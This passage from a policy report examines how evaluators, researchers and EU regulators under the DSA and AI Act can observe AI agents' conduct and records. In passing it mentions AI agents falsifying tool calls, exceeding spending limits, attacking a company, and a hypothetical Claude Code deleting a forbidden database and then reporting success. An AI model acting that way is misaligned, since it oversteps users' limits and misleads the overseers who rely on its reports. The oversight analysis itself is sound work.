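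| Approval of findings | None | None for the report as a whole; Apollo needs attestation or independent evidence for employees' statements; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
| The evaluator's reply | Can question redactions publicly | Can explain how redactions affected its conclusions |

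METR's position at Anthropic is stronger than Apollo's at OpenAI. With general access to internal systems, METR can follow a clue from one system to another, while Apollo would have to check whether the next system was within its scope. But OpenAI's assessors have better publication terms than SecureBio, whose report needs Anthropic's approval. Readers can also judge OpenAI's terms in some detail from the assessors' announcements, whereas the account of METR's terms above comes from Anthropic.

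OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Von Arx pointed to the lack of access to OpenAI's Slack, where employees' messages might show, for instance, whom they told about the agents' message board in May. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

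OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A gradual start is defensible, and six weeks may be enough to check a set of tests for obvious gaps. But in September Altman didn't describe employee-like access as a distant goal. OpenAI could make the promise credible again by setting a date for that access.

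### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October, during these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond this, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

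The researchers call this explanation a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

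After they were dismissed, the three wrote a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and may have legitimate reasons to keep it private. The researchers naturally want to defend themselves. It's also possible that they broke a rule and that OpenAI would have overlooked this in less outspoken employees.

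For embedded evaluation, the dismissals' effect on other employees may matter more than the reason for them. On both accounts, contact with an outside safety organisation played a part. An engineer whom OpenAI approves to speak to Apollo will remember this, and may give short answers even if OpenAI acted properly. OpenAI could help by giving approved employees written rules on what they may disclose and promising that honest answers within those rules will not count against them, though a promise from their employer is weaker than a legal right. The researchers' public letter in September had already asked for protection from retaliation.

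### Six people and the comparison with bank examiners

Six evaluators can't cover a whole AI laboratory. It trains and runs many models at once, and they would need to understand training, computer security, monitoring and the company's internal politics.

They can still do much more than the July investigators, who spent a combined 18 working days on site. Six people working full time do that much in three days. They also don't need to read everything. They can work from samples, as auditors routinely do, as long as they choose the samples themselves and can look further when they find something odd. METR's team at Anthropic appears to have more of this freedom than any of OpenAI's assessors.

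A small team could also use AI to search records and bring in specialists for particular risks, as Anthropic has with SecureBio. The July investigation showed how unreliable AI searches can be, so the team would need time to check the results by hand. Six people are probably enough to test a few important claims each quarter, but not to certify that nothing else is wrong.

Bank supervision is a model for what a permanent presence could become. US supervisors have long stationed examiners in the largest banks, sometimes in teams of dozens. Like embedded evaluators, the examiners work among the people they assess, learn how the institution operates, and can notice problems between formal reviews.

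Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and the published terms give those evaluators no power to stop a training run or require the company to fix a problem. A bank, by contrast, can't choose its examiners, restrict their questions to an agreed list or dismiss them after four months. Examiners are entitled to see the bank's records, and their agency can order it to change its practices.

METR and Apollo do have an advantage over bank examiners, because they can publish their findings, and this is the main source of their influence. Much of what examiners find is confidential by law, so a bank's customers may never hear of a weakness that its examiners have known about for years.

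Examiners who spend years at one bank can also become too sympathetic to it, which is partly why supervisors rotate them. Embedded evaluators face a similar risk, especially since AI companies might offer them jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. METR has less financial reason to please the companies because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it needs access to do this work, and the companies still decide whether to invite it back.

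## Researchers' access to records of conduct: the Digital Services Act and Anthropic's filtered conversations

The METR employees who work inside Anthropic can't read customers' data. Two other arrangements give outsiders some access to this kind of data. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services adopted in 2022, gives regulators, auditors and approved researchers rights to access records of the largest platforms. In 2026, Anthropic voluntarily let three research groups study about 750,000 conversations with its Claude models, but showed them only summaries.

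### Three observer roles on the same platforms

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large, with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority whose tasks include assessing researchers' applications, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Requests for a company's data go through the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

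The table follows the adopted text of the Act, as published by the Council of the EU. It separates approved ("vetted") researchers from those who use only public data.

| Observer | Who approves them | What they can demand | How the platform can object | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Nobody; the Act gives the powers | Data needed to check compliance, explanations of algorithms and, for the Commission, inspections | It can challenge a formal decision in court | The Commission's decisions, without confidential details |
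| Auditor | The platform, which hires them | All relevant data and premises, answers to questions | It has no right to refuse, but can cut confidential details from the public report | The audit report, within three months |
| Vetted researcher | The coordinator | Data needed for one approved project | It can ask for changes, on two grounds | The results, free of charge |
| Researcher using public data | Nobody, but they must meet conditions on independence, funding and security | Data that anyone can see on the platform, in real time where possible | The Act sets out no procedure | Whatever the researcher chooses |

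Regulators have the widest access. Under Article 40, the Commission or the coordinator can demand data and make the platform explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Under Article 69, Commission officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question any member of staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak with, but it could not choose which employees officials question during an inspection.

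A company must submit to the inspection if the Commission orders it by formal decision. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the refusal lasts. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €200 million, plus up to about €2.7 million a day.

Article 72 covers continuing supervision and may matter more for AI, since services change often. The Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, require a company to keep relevant documents, and appoint outside experts. An order to keep documents could prevent a loss of data like the one that hampered the invoice audit, if it came in time. Article 84 binds the experts to professional secrecy, so, like bank examiners, they can publish little of what they find.

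The Commission can also impose interim measures when users are at risk of serious damage, order a platform to comply with the Act, and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The platform also picks the auditor, since the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines an auditing organisation as one that the audited company has contracted. To limit this conflict of interest, an auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

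The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and if it could not examine something, it must explain why. Unless the opinion is positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. If the company cuts confidential information from the public report, it must send the complete version to the Commission and the coordinator, with its reasons for the cuts. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no comparable protection, because no public authority was entitled to see what OpenAI had removed.

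However, the audit only checks compliance with the DSA. An AI shopping service could receive a positive opinion while its agents quietly exceeded customers' spending limits, if the DSA didn't cover that kind of harm.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both answers prompts and searches the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

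It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the duties as applying to the search function, and expect the Commission's supervision to answer many of the open questions. Business Standard reports that the Commission will be able to examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable". If a user asks a ChatGPT agent to find a hotel and pay for it, the search is probably covered, but the payment and the agent's messages to the hotel may not be, even though they are better evidence of how the agent treated people.

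The DSA does little for observers of the other agent platforms. Its strictest rules require 45 million EU users, and far fewer people own agents on Moltbook, so the site would need enough human readers to reach that number. Agent 365 probably isn't an online platform under the DSA, because it keeps its customers' records private rather than making them available to the public. But the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* also covers Reddit, where automated accounts post among people. A researcher could ask Reddit for its records of accounts that it suspects are agents.

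### One researcher's request

Suppose a sociologist in Bologna suspects that ChatGPT's search function steers women towards lower-paid jobs than equally qualified men. In February 2027, she decides to ask for a sample of job searches, with the answers users received. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which fills in the details of Article 40, sets out the procedure:

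1. She opens an account on the Commission's data access portal and looks through OpenAI's catalogue of data. She can also request data that the catalogue doesn't list.
2. She applies to the Irish coordinator, or to the Italian one, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on. She has to show that she belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests. She also discloses her funding, explains why she needs the data and how she will protect it, and promises to publish her results free of charge.
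3. The Irish coordinator has 80 working days to approve the request or explain why it can't. It can take longer in justified cases.
4. If it approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" with the dates and conditions of access, and publishes an overview on the portal.
5. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, and the coordinator has another 15 to decide.
6. If OpenAI still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which it must pay for. The two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and at most 40 more to finish. The coordinator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if they don't agree.
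7. OpenAI gives her access and tells the coordinator within three working days.

If every step took the full time allowed and access had to wait until mediation ended, the researcher would get the data after nearly eight months. That delay is acceptable for a study of discrimination, but far too long for an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

Under Article 40, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, OpenAI can ask for changes to a data request only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. In both cases it must propose another way to meet the request. The delegated regulation adds that commercial considerations aren't grounds for automatic refusal, but may justify stricter conditions. OpenAI therefore has to convince a public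 authority, whereas in July it decided for itself which transcripts to hand over.

Her request could still fail on the ground that OpenAI does not have the data. Nothing in the delegated regulation requires a platform to preserve data while an application is pending. If OpenAI deleted search records after 30 days, she would get none from the period that had made her suspicious. She could ask for future records instead, but by then OpenAI could have read the overview on the portal and changed how its search handles jobs.

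Since the searches may mention health or family, the coordinator would probably require a secure processing environment, in which she can analyse the data but not take it away. The environment's operator has to show that it:

- gives each researcher a personal login that opens only the approved data;
- logs her access, so that someone can later check what she did;
- guards against unauthorised copying or changes;
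- provides enough computing power for the project.

OpenAI must also supply documents that explain the data, and it can't restrict standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request says so.

OpenAI could run the environment itself or have another organisation run it. An outside operator would be better for a study that could embarrass the company, because OpenAI would not hold the logs of the researcher's searches. Article 40 gives OpenAI no right to approve her conclusions. Only the coordinator can end her access on the grounds that she no longer meets the conditions, and it has to hear her side first.

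She still couldn't interview OpenAI's engineers or test unreleased models, because Article 40 entitles vetted researchers only to data. But like anyone else, she could send ChatGPT pairs of identical CVs under male and female names. If its answers differed, she could check the records to see whether the same thing happened to real users.

### Enforcement so far

Before the DSA, researchers depended on data that platforms chose to share, as Coimisiún na Meán points out. Platforms have since become less willing to share, partly to stop rival AI companies from training on their data, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). A legal right to data therefore matters more now than when the EU adopted the Act.

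In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms barred even researchers who met the DSA's conditions from collecting public posts automatically. Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission's DSA fines totalled €870 million by the end of August 2026, including €550 million against the online marketplace AliExpress.

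The X decision shows that a platform can't simply use its terms of service to keep researchers out. It concerned data that anyone could already see, so it doesn't show how well the vetted route works. The delegated regulation took effect on 29 October 2025. Coordinators had until about late February 2026 to answer the first applications under it, and a disputed request could have run into the summer, so there is little experience for judging how often platforms will object or how strictly coordinators will treat their objections.

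### How Anthropic's filter works

Claude has no comparable designation, so researchers who want to study its conversations need Anthropic's permission. In 2026 Anthropic offered a form of aggregate access, meaning access to summaries or statistics of records without the records themselves. This access uses a tool that *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations without people reading them. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

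Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains the process, which begins with the researchers' own questions:

1. The researchers write a fixed set of questions to ask about every conversation, such as what task the user is working on or whether Claude pushes back. A simple program can answer some of them, such as how many messages the user sent.
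2. Anthropic tries the questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, so that the researchers can compare the answers with the text. Its legal and privacy staff then review the final version.
3. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and extracts its features by answering the questions.
4. Software turns the open-ended answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together. It simply counts multiple-choice answers.
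5. Claude writes a name and a short description for each group.
6. The tool drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. It merges some small groups so that they reach the minimum.
7. Anthropic's staff read the name and description of every remaining group, remove or change some, and send the results to the researchers.

If a woman in Leeds asks Claude how to challenge her dismissal from a supermarket she names, Claude might record that the user wants help with an employment dispute. The researchers would see a group labelled something like "seeking guidance on employment disputes" and its share of the sample. They wouldn't see the supermarket, the city or anything she wrote.

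### What the three teams studied

Each team had its own sample from April and May 2026. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. METR studied Claude Code, which works on software for its users and so is closest to the agents on shared platforms. The findings come from Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, whose appendix gives the figures for what Anthropic withheld.

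| Team | Question | Results | Groups Anthropic removed or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How do people and Claude divide the work? | Over half of conversations involved consequential tasks; people set the direction in nearly three-quarters | 1.9%, covering 4.28% of conversations |
| Oxford | How do people feel when using Claude? | Warmth from Claude went with positive feelings, and refusals with users pushing back | 3.33%, covering 3.85% of conversations |
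| METR | How much time does Claude save programmers? | Newer models seemed to save more time | 1.8%, covering 2.96% of conversations |

Oxford and METR had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic published its account, so their results are preliminary.

The Stanford study also found that difficulties in working with Claude were often useful because they made people clarify what they wanted. Most surprisingly, people handed over a lot of consequential work, especially legal and financial questions, though earlier research suggested that they kept such work for themselves. But Claude decided which tasks counted as consequential, and the sample excluded business customers.

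Oxford's results show which behaviours occur together, but not which causes the other. Claude's refusals may annoy people, or people who are already hostile may make more requests that Claude refuses.

METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimate with the time the work actually took. It checked Claude's estimates against known times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. This is encouraging, but it can't rule out that Claude consistently overestimates. If Claude estimated two, four and six hours for tasks that really take one, two and three, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated time saved would still be far too high. The comparison between old and new models is more reliable, provided Claude overestimates equally for both.

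The teams chose their own questions and could publish results that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that might help people break its rules. It asked the teams to correct some of their descriptions of the tool. It has published the data it gave them, so other researchers can check the analysis.

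Anthropic still chose the teams, all of which it already knew and trusted, and had the final say on what data they received. A coordinator under the DSA is better placed to admit a researcher the company doesn't like.

### What the filter hides

A minimum group size hides rare cases first. Suppose Claude gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations. If the minimum were 50, the tool would drop them or merge them into a larger group about health. Across ten million conversations, the same rate would produce 1,000 with dangerous advice.

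Multiple-choice questions can reveal a little more. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations are marked as low frustration and 29% as medium, so the remaining one must be high. An observer would know that this conversation exists but nothing else about it.

This loss comes from protecting privacy, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. It gave specialists at Imperial College London the teams' results, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. The audit is good evidence that the published summaries protect people. Raising the minimum would reduce the remaining risk, but would also hide more of the rare harms that an ethics monitor looks for.

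The filter also hides the sequence of actions within a single conversation. If a Claude Code user forbids changes to a database, but Claude deletes it and then reports success, the order of events shows both the breach and the deception. The results might contain a group about unauthorised changes, but no researcher could open the conversation to see what the user had said or whether Claude had understood. Researchers also cannot follow one person or agent from week to week, because every study uses a new random sample. Anthropic's help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, describes this as deliberate, with the tool "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior".

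Researchers also can't check Claude's reading against the conversations, whereas the July investigators had transcripts to check against. The model used in July tended to judge in the agents' favor, but Anthropic warns of the opposite tendency. Its tool encourages Claude to describe harm clearly, and Claude may describe a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one.

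An early validation found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group. But it tested only how well the tool identified topics, not how well it judged Claude's behaviour or users' feelings, which an observer of conduct needs to know. A second run on the same data would also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead.

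Testing the questions on WildChat first reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. WildChat's conversations are more casual than Claude's usual traffic, so some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. Anthropic removed all of the tool's answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the question's wording had made them inaccurate.

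Some gaps come from Anthropic's choices about the data. The samples excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers, and companies that build their own agents on Claude generally use the API. Anthropic also withheld groups that described how users got around its safeguards, though it told the researchers why it had altered or removed each one. Withholding them from a public dataset is sensible because the descriptions could serve as instructions. A safety researcher might still need them, and could perhaps view them under a separate confidentiality agreement.

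### Using the two routes to look for discrimination

An equality body that suspected an AI service of giving women worse career advice could start with aggregate access. It could ask what salary the AI suggested and whether the user had mentioned being a man or a woman, then compare the results. If the AI suggested a salary below €30,000 to 30% of the women and 20% of the men, the difference would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove discrimination, because the men might have had more experience or asked about different jobs.

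To find out, someone would need the conversations so they could compare individual women and men with similar qualifications. A vetted researcher could request them under the DSA. Many equality bodies aren't research organisations, so they would need to partner with a university and present the work as research into a wider risk, not as help with one woman's complaint. Bodies that protect fundamental rights may have separate powers under the EU AI Act. A charity could use the DSA's right to public data on its own, but that right doesn't cover private conversations.

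Ethics monitors cannot currently rely on both the DSA and Anthropic's programme for access to records from the same service. The DSA covers at least ChatGPT's search function, while Anthropic's programme provides filtered conversations from Claude. Anthropic has not yet decided whether it can expand the programme.

OpenAI could apply Anthropic's approach to a request under the Digital Services Act by offering the researcher filtered summaries instead of conversations. The Act would allow it to propose this as long as the summaries were sufficient for the purpose of the request. They probably would be for a study of how often people ask ChatGPT about jobs. But the sociologist in Bologna has to compare equally qualified people, so the Digital Services Coordinator should insist on individual records in a secure environment.

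## What the EU AI Act lets authorities see

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems and the models they run on, and it lets public authorities see the records those rules require. An equality body that suspects an AI service of discrimination can use the Act to see these records without presenting its inquiry as research. The Act gives researchers no access, so they have to rely on other rights, such as those the DSA gives vetted researchers.

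The first amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Omnibus rewrote the articles on the Commission's AI Office and on bodies that protect fundamental rights, and it postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It did not change the articles on logs, national authorities' access, confidentiality and the Commission's access to models.

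### How the Act reaches agents

The Act's definition of an AI system easily covers an agent, because it includes any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. But most of the duties that matter to an observer depend on the agent's purpose or the model it uses.

An agent is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives filtering CVs, scoring credit applications and pricing insurance as examples. Booking flights and paying invoices aren't on the list, so the Act wouldn't require the travel or invoice agent in the earlier examples to keep logs.

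The other route for authorities is through the general-purpose model an agent runs on, such as GPT or Claude. The model's developer must document it, whatever customers build with it. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce that risk.

The Act divides responsibility for an agent between the provider, which develops it and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A firm that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Many owners of agents on Moltbook are probably exempt from those duties for this reason.

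A provider can argue that its system isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider must document that assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it. According to Help Net Security, the argument is hard to make for an agent that acts on what its tools return. A provider can't use it for a hiring agent that profiles applicants, because the Act always treats profiling for a listed purpose as high-risk.

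A provider also can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several agents. Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked agents as a single system if their actions together serve a high-risk purpose. She points out that this doesn't cover separately controlled agents that together cause harm without serving a high-risk purpose. For example, several shopping agents might raise prices by reacting to one another, though competition law may be a better tool for that.

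The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, although an attack on a real company is hard to call a test.

The Omnibus added "Agentic AI" to the Act's list of codes that show which technologies a certification body is competent to assess, but the code creates no duties for agents.

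### The logs that must exist

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and let the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. The Act has no such list for hiring agents, so their providers decide which events are relevant.

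Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which may require keeping the logs longer. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different limit. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. An employer that ran a hiring agent through Microsoft's Agent 365 would have to rely on Purview's audit log, because Agent 365 deletes its own activity data too soon.

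A log kept for the six-month minimum can still fail to explain a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share, because failures often come from unclear delegation or weak oversight. Whether Article 12 legally requires more is debatable, since it specifies the purposes of logging rather than the fields to record. But an authority would want to know whether a recruiter read the agent's recommendation before accepting it.

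*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system that used agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Internal auditors found that the logs contained the agents' tool calls, but nobody could match them to the applicants' cases. When one agent handed work to another, it was also unclear which had made the decision. The team concluded that the main evidence should be the messages between agents, with a case number attached to each. This is one deployment, described by the people who built it, but the same problems could occur in any system where several agents handle thousands of people.

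Article 12 doesn't explicitly require logs that nobody can alter. Help Net Security's article recommends giving each entry a cryptographic signature linked to the previous one, using a key that the agent can't access, so that later changes can be detected. Its author is developing a product that does this, but the falsified tool calls in the July transcripts show that the problem is real. But signatures can't reveal actions that were never logged or show whether an entry was accurate when it was logged.

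### What national authorities can demand

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law. *Article 74*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that providers of high-risk AI systems must give these authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their tasks, remotely if appropriate. Under Article 21, an authority can also make a reasoned request for the automatic logs that the provider controls.

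Authorities face a stricter test for source code. An authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that it has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. An authority that suspects a hiring agent of marking down older applicants would start with the provider's own bias tests and perhaps submit applications that differ only in age. It could demand the code only if the results were inconclusive.

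This order makes sense for protecting trade secrets but could cause a dispute over agents. An agent's standing instructions for ranking applicants may be stored in the source code. A provider could then insist that the authority pass the stricter test for source code before seeing them. The authority could reply that the documentation has to describe the system's logic anyway, so it should include the instructions.

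Authorities also have general powers under EU product law. They can inspect premises without warning, obtain a product under a cover identity to examine it, and order a company to correct or withdraw it. A cover identity is valuable for testing agents because a provider that doesn't know who is testing can't prepare its agent for the test.

### Equality bodies and other protectors of rights

Article 77 lets national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, obtain information and documents created or kept under the Act if they need them for their work. Of these, equality bodies are the clearest example of ethics monitors with legal powers.

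Before the Omnibus, such a body could request documents directly from a company and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It now sends its request to the authority, which must provide access and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists Article 77 among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakens or complicates.

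The change makes every request depend on a second office that may be short of staff. But that office has stronger powers to make a company answer, and it must supply the material in machine-readable form. The European Parliament and Council also made clear that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. An equality body with strong national powers therefore loses little. Because "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline, a body without such powers could wait a long time.

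If the documents aren't enough to establish whether there was an infringement, the rights body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The authority must closely involve the rights body in the test. The Omnibus left this part of Article 77 unchanged, and in discrimination cases a test may be more useful than the documents.

### The AI Office's powers over systems and models

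After the Omnibus, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the sole supervisor of providers for two categories of AI systems. The first covers systems built on a model developed by the provider or another company in its corporate group. The second covers systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine under the DSA, a designation that now includes ChatGPT's search function. National authorities still supervise some systems in the first category, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts and some in finance, as well as deployers outside the provider's corporate group.

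The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, and some others. It can request information informally or by a binding decision. A company may decline an informal request but must not mislead the Office in responding. The Office can also order a company to give access to its system, explain it, and keep any data needed to check compliance. Its inspection powers and its daily penalties for resisting an order are much like the Commission's under the DSA.

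Under Article 91, the Commission can demand that a model's developer hand over the documentation the Act requires and any further information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

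These experts resemble the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, except that the company doesn't choose them or have to agree to their questions. Article 92 doesn't mention the model's weights, although "other technical means" may include examining them. It also doesn't entitle the experts to customers' records, so they couldn't see what the model did on a particular platform.

| Authority | When it can act | What it can obtain | Main limit |
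|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority (Articles 21 and 74) | When it needs the material to supervise a high-risk system | Documentation, datasets, logs | Logs only if the provider controls them |
| The same authority, for source code (Article 74) | When it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have failed | Source code | Reasoned request; both conditions must hold |
| Rights body (Article 77) | When it needs the material for its mandate | Information and documents created under the Act; a test if these are insufficient | Must go through the market surveillance authority |
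| AI Office, for systems (Articles 75 and 75a) | When it supervises the system; a formal investigation needs reasonable suspicion | The same as a national authority, plus explanations and orders to keep data | Only the two groups of systems, with exceptions |
| Commission, for models (Article 91) | When it needs to check a developer's compliance | Documentation and further information | Concerns the model, not each use of it |
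| AI Office or its experts, for models (Article 92) | When information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code | Must first consult the board of EU countries' representatives |

A national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can also ask the AI Office for that information. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 75, the AI Office must supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant.

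Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code and investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Companies therefore have less reason to withhold material from authorities than from an evaluator who might later work for a competitor. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, with the company's name and any fine, but not the evidence, so the public may learn only the outcome.

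The Commission itself also faces a restriction under the Omnibus's introductory text, which lets officials use information gathered under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the Commission inspected OpenAI under the DSA and found records suggesting that ChatGPT's search function discriminated against women, it would need OpenAI's consent to use them in an AI Act case. Without that consent, it would presumably have to demand the records again.

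### A hiring agent that calls another firm's agent

Suppose in early 2028 a supermarket chain uses a hiring agent made by a software company, Alder. Alder's agent sends each applicant's work history over a shared platform to an agent from another company, Birch, which summarizes long documents and flags anything unusual. Birch sells its agent for many purposes, such as checking suppliers. Both agents use models from other companies.

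An applicant who spent two years at home with her children receives a rejection on 1 March. Birch's agent had flagged an "unexplained gap", and Alder's agent had ranked her lower because of it. She has never heard of either company. On 20 August she complains to the national equality body that the supermarket penalises career breaks, which would put women at a disadvantage.

| Who may hold evidence | What the equality body needs | How it can ask | Why the record may be missing |
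|---|---|---|---|
| The supermarket | The reason for the rejection; the agent's logs; results for men and women | Directly if national law allows; otherwise through the market surveillance authority | The six months have passed, or nobody recorded what the recruiter did |
| Alder | Bias tests, instructions, logs | Through the authority | The log shows a call to Birch but not the applicant or the message |
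| Birch | The work history it received and the warning it returned | Through the authority, if the Act covers Birch's agent | Birch had no duty to log, or used a different case number |
| The platform operator | The messages between the two agents | Perhaps only voluntarily or under another law | The operator never stored them |
| The developer of Alder's model | Known biases of the model | The authority asks the AI Office | The documents don't describe individual decisions |

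The equality body's first problem is that the supermarket and Alder can delete the logs of the application on 1 September, 12 days after the applicant complains, if they keep logs for only six months. The Omnibus explicitly lets the AI Office order companies to keep data, but it doesn't give national authorities the same power. The equality body should therefore write to the supermarket immediately and ask it to preserve everything. The applicant can also request her own data under data protection law. The supermarket would do better to keep the logs for as long as a rejected applicant can sue, which is arguably the period that suits the logs' purpose.

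Once it has the supermarket's answer, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for Alder's documentation and logs, which may be the first sign that Birch was involved. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the authority could treat the two agents as one system because together they influence a hiring decision. The fact that the warning came from Birch would then not relieve Alder of responsibility.

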